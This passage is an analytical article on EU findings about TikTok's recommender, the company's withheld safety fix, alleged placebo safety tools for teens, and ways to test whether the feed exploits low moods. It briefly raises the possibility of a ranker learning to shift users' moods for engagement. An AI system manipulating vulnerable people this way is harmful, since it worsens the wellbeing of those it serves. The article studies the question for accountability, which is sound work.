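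These findings are preliminary. TikTok disputes them, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and contest it. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of global annual turnover.

In February 2026 the European Commission issued another preliminary finding, on addictive design. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, not yet law, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

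TikTok internally reviewed the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. According to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, and 73% of them had themes of sadness or personal struggles. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but he was in a control group that did not get the change. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company used this group, which made up 10% of US users, to measure engagement. Two senators sent TikTok 13 questions about the experiment, which covered 15 million people, and asked for answers by 1 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok's safety experiment*).

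A New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok ran "ghost" and "placebo" tests on thousands of children and teenagers who tried to turn on a safety feature, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) adds that the alleged tests measured engagement and advertising revenue, and that TikTok disputes the claims. Neither article reports a court ruling on them. TikTok has separately reached a settlement in Alabama, but EU officials told Martin that it does not address the recommender as deeply as their own case does.

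### Four explanations for the same feed

The mechanism the Commission describes is ordinary interest matching. In the press release that Bot Mutiny quotes, the Commission says the system treats watching and liking as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of the same.

A feed full of sad videos is weak evidence that a system has detected depression or made anyone more depressed, because a ranker can produce such a feed without estimating mood and without any change in the user's tastes. Suppose a feed starts with 5% sad videos, and the ranker sets each category's share of the next batch in proportion to the time the user spent on it in the last one. If the user watches sad videos 1.5 times as long as others, the odds of a sad video multiply by 1.5 with each batch, and the share reaches around 75% after about ten batches. If the user watches them only 10% longer, reaching a similar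 share takes about 42 batches.

Interest matching can still be a form of exploitation. If a person lingers on sad videos because of a low mood, a ranker that responds to the lingering is responding to the mood. If the resulting feed also leaves the person worse off, that is implicit exploitation. It is unclear whether the feed only follows the mood or also worsens it, and whether a worse mood brings the system more reward.

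User choice explains part of the pattern, since people watch these videos. It explains less if the Commission is right that "not interested" stops working, because the feed would then be selecting videos by watch time despite the user's stated wish. Kelly and Sharot found that people in a worse mood went on to read more negative pages, so people can seek out such content without a recommender.

The documents contain stronger evidence of deliberate experiments than of deliberate emotional targeting. The company deliberately withheld a protection from a control group, and according to the internal review, the protection failed to reach this user "by design". TikTok also needs some way to recognise harmful subjects in order to limit repeated exposure to them, so it could in principle count how many sad videos each person watches. But in its two findings, which concern risk assessment and mitigation,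 the Commission does not accuse TikTok of setting out to find sad users and profit from their sadness.

Outsiders could separate the four explanations with the following comparisons:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest matching | The deployed ranker against one that receives only the topics a person has watched | Vulnerable users get about as many distressing videos from both |
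| User choice | Feeds built on stated wishes against feeds built on watch time | People choose similar videos in both and don't regret it |
| Deliberate targeting | Internal objectives, content labels and lists of model inputs | Staff chose an emotional state as a means of raising engagement |
| Learned exploitation | A ranker trained on long-term engagement against one trained only on the next response | Vulnerable users return sooner with the first and feel worse |

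To make the comparisons between feeds, a company would have to assign users to feeds at random and measure their vulnerability beforehand. For the last comparison, it would also need to ask users over several months how they feel, because more frequent visits without worse wellbeing could mean that the service is better.

### What outsiders would need

Researchers can run some tests without a company's help by using automated accounts whose only signal to the recommender is how long they watch each video. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies documenting how TikTok can draw children who engage with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Tests with automated accounts can show that a feed narrows in response to behaviour, but not that it harms anybody or changes what they want, because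 the accounts have no moods or desires.

A test account can imitate behavior that might reveal a user's mood. Researchers could create matched accounts that watch the same topics for the same number of seconds. Half would open the app repeatedly at 3 a.m., and half would do so in the afternoon. If the late-night accounts got more distressing videos, the feed would be responding to more than topics. New accounts with no history would show how much of the difference came from the hour alone. To detect a rise in the share of distressing videos from 20% to 25% at two standard errors, researchers would need about 560 videos in each group if the videos were independent of each other. Videos shown to the same account are not independent, so the test would need many accounts.

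The most useful data on real users would be logs of every item the system considered, including the scores of those it didn't show. Researchers could use them to check whether a ranker ever passes over more engaging items for long periods in order to change a user first, as Evans and Kasirzadeh's agent did. The logs would also need to include the probability of each choice. YouTube's engineers couldn't record these probabilities because many components contributed to each choice and some were deterministic, so they trained a neural network to estimate them. *KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset from Kuaishou, avoids this problem for some videos because Kuaishou showed them at random, but showing single videos at random can't reveal the effect of a month of similar ones.

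European researchers may get more access to platform data. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission adopted preliminary findings in October 2025 on TikTok's duty to give researchers access to public data. Public data alone would not reveal what the app showed to a particular person.

Data from the control group in TikTok's experiment could be more informative than any of these sources. If TikTok assigned people to it at random, comparing them with everyone else would show how much repetition raises watch time, and for whom. Assuming 2% of users are vulnerable, 300,000 of them would be in the control group and 2.7 million outside it. If daily watch time has a standard deviation of an hour, a difference of about 14 seconds a day between the averages of these two groups would be detectable at two standard errors. An outsider would need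 the assignments, each user's watch time before and after, and a measure of vulnerability from before the experiment, such as a questionnaire. They would also need a record of how people felt afterwards to tell whether repetition affected more than watch time.
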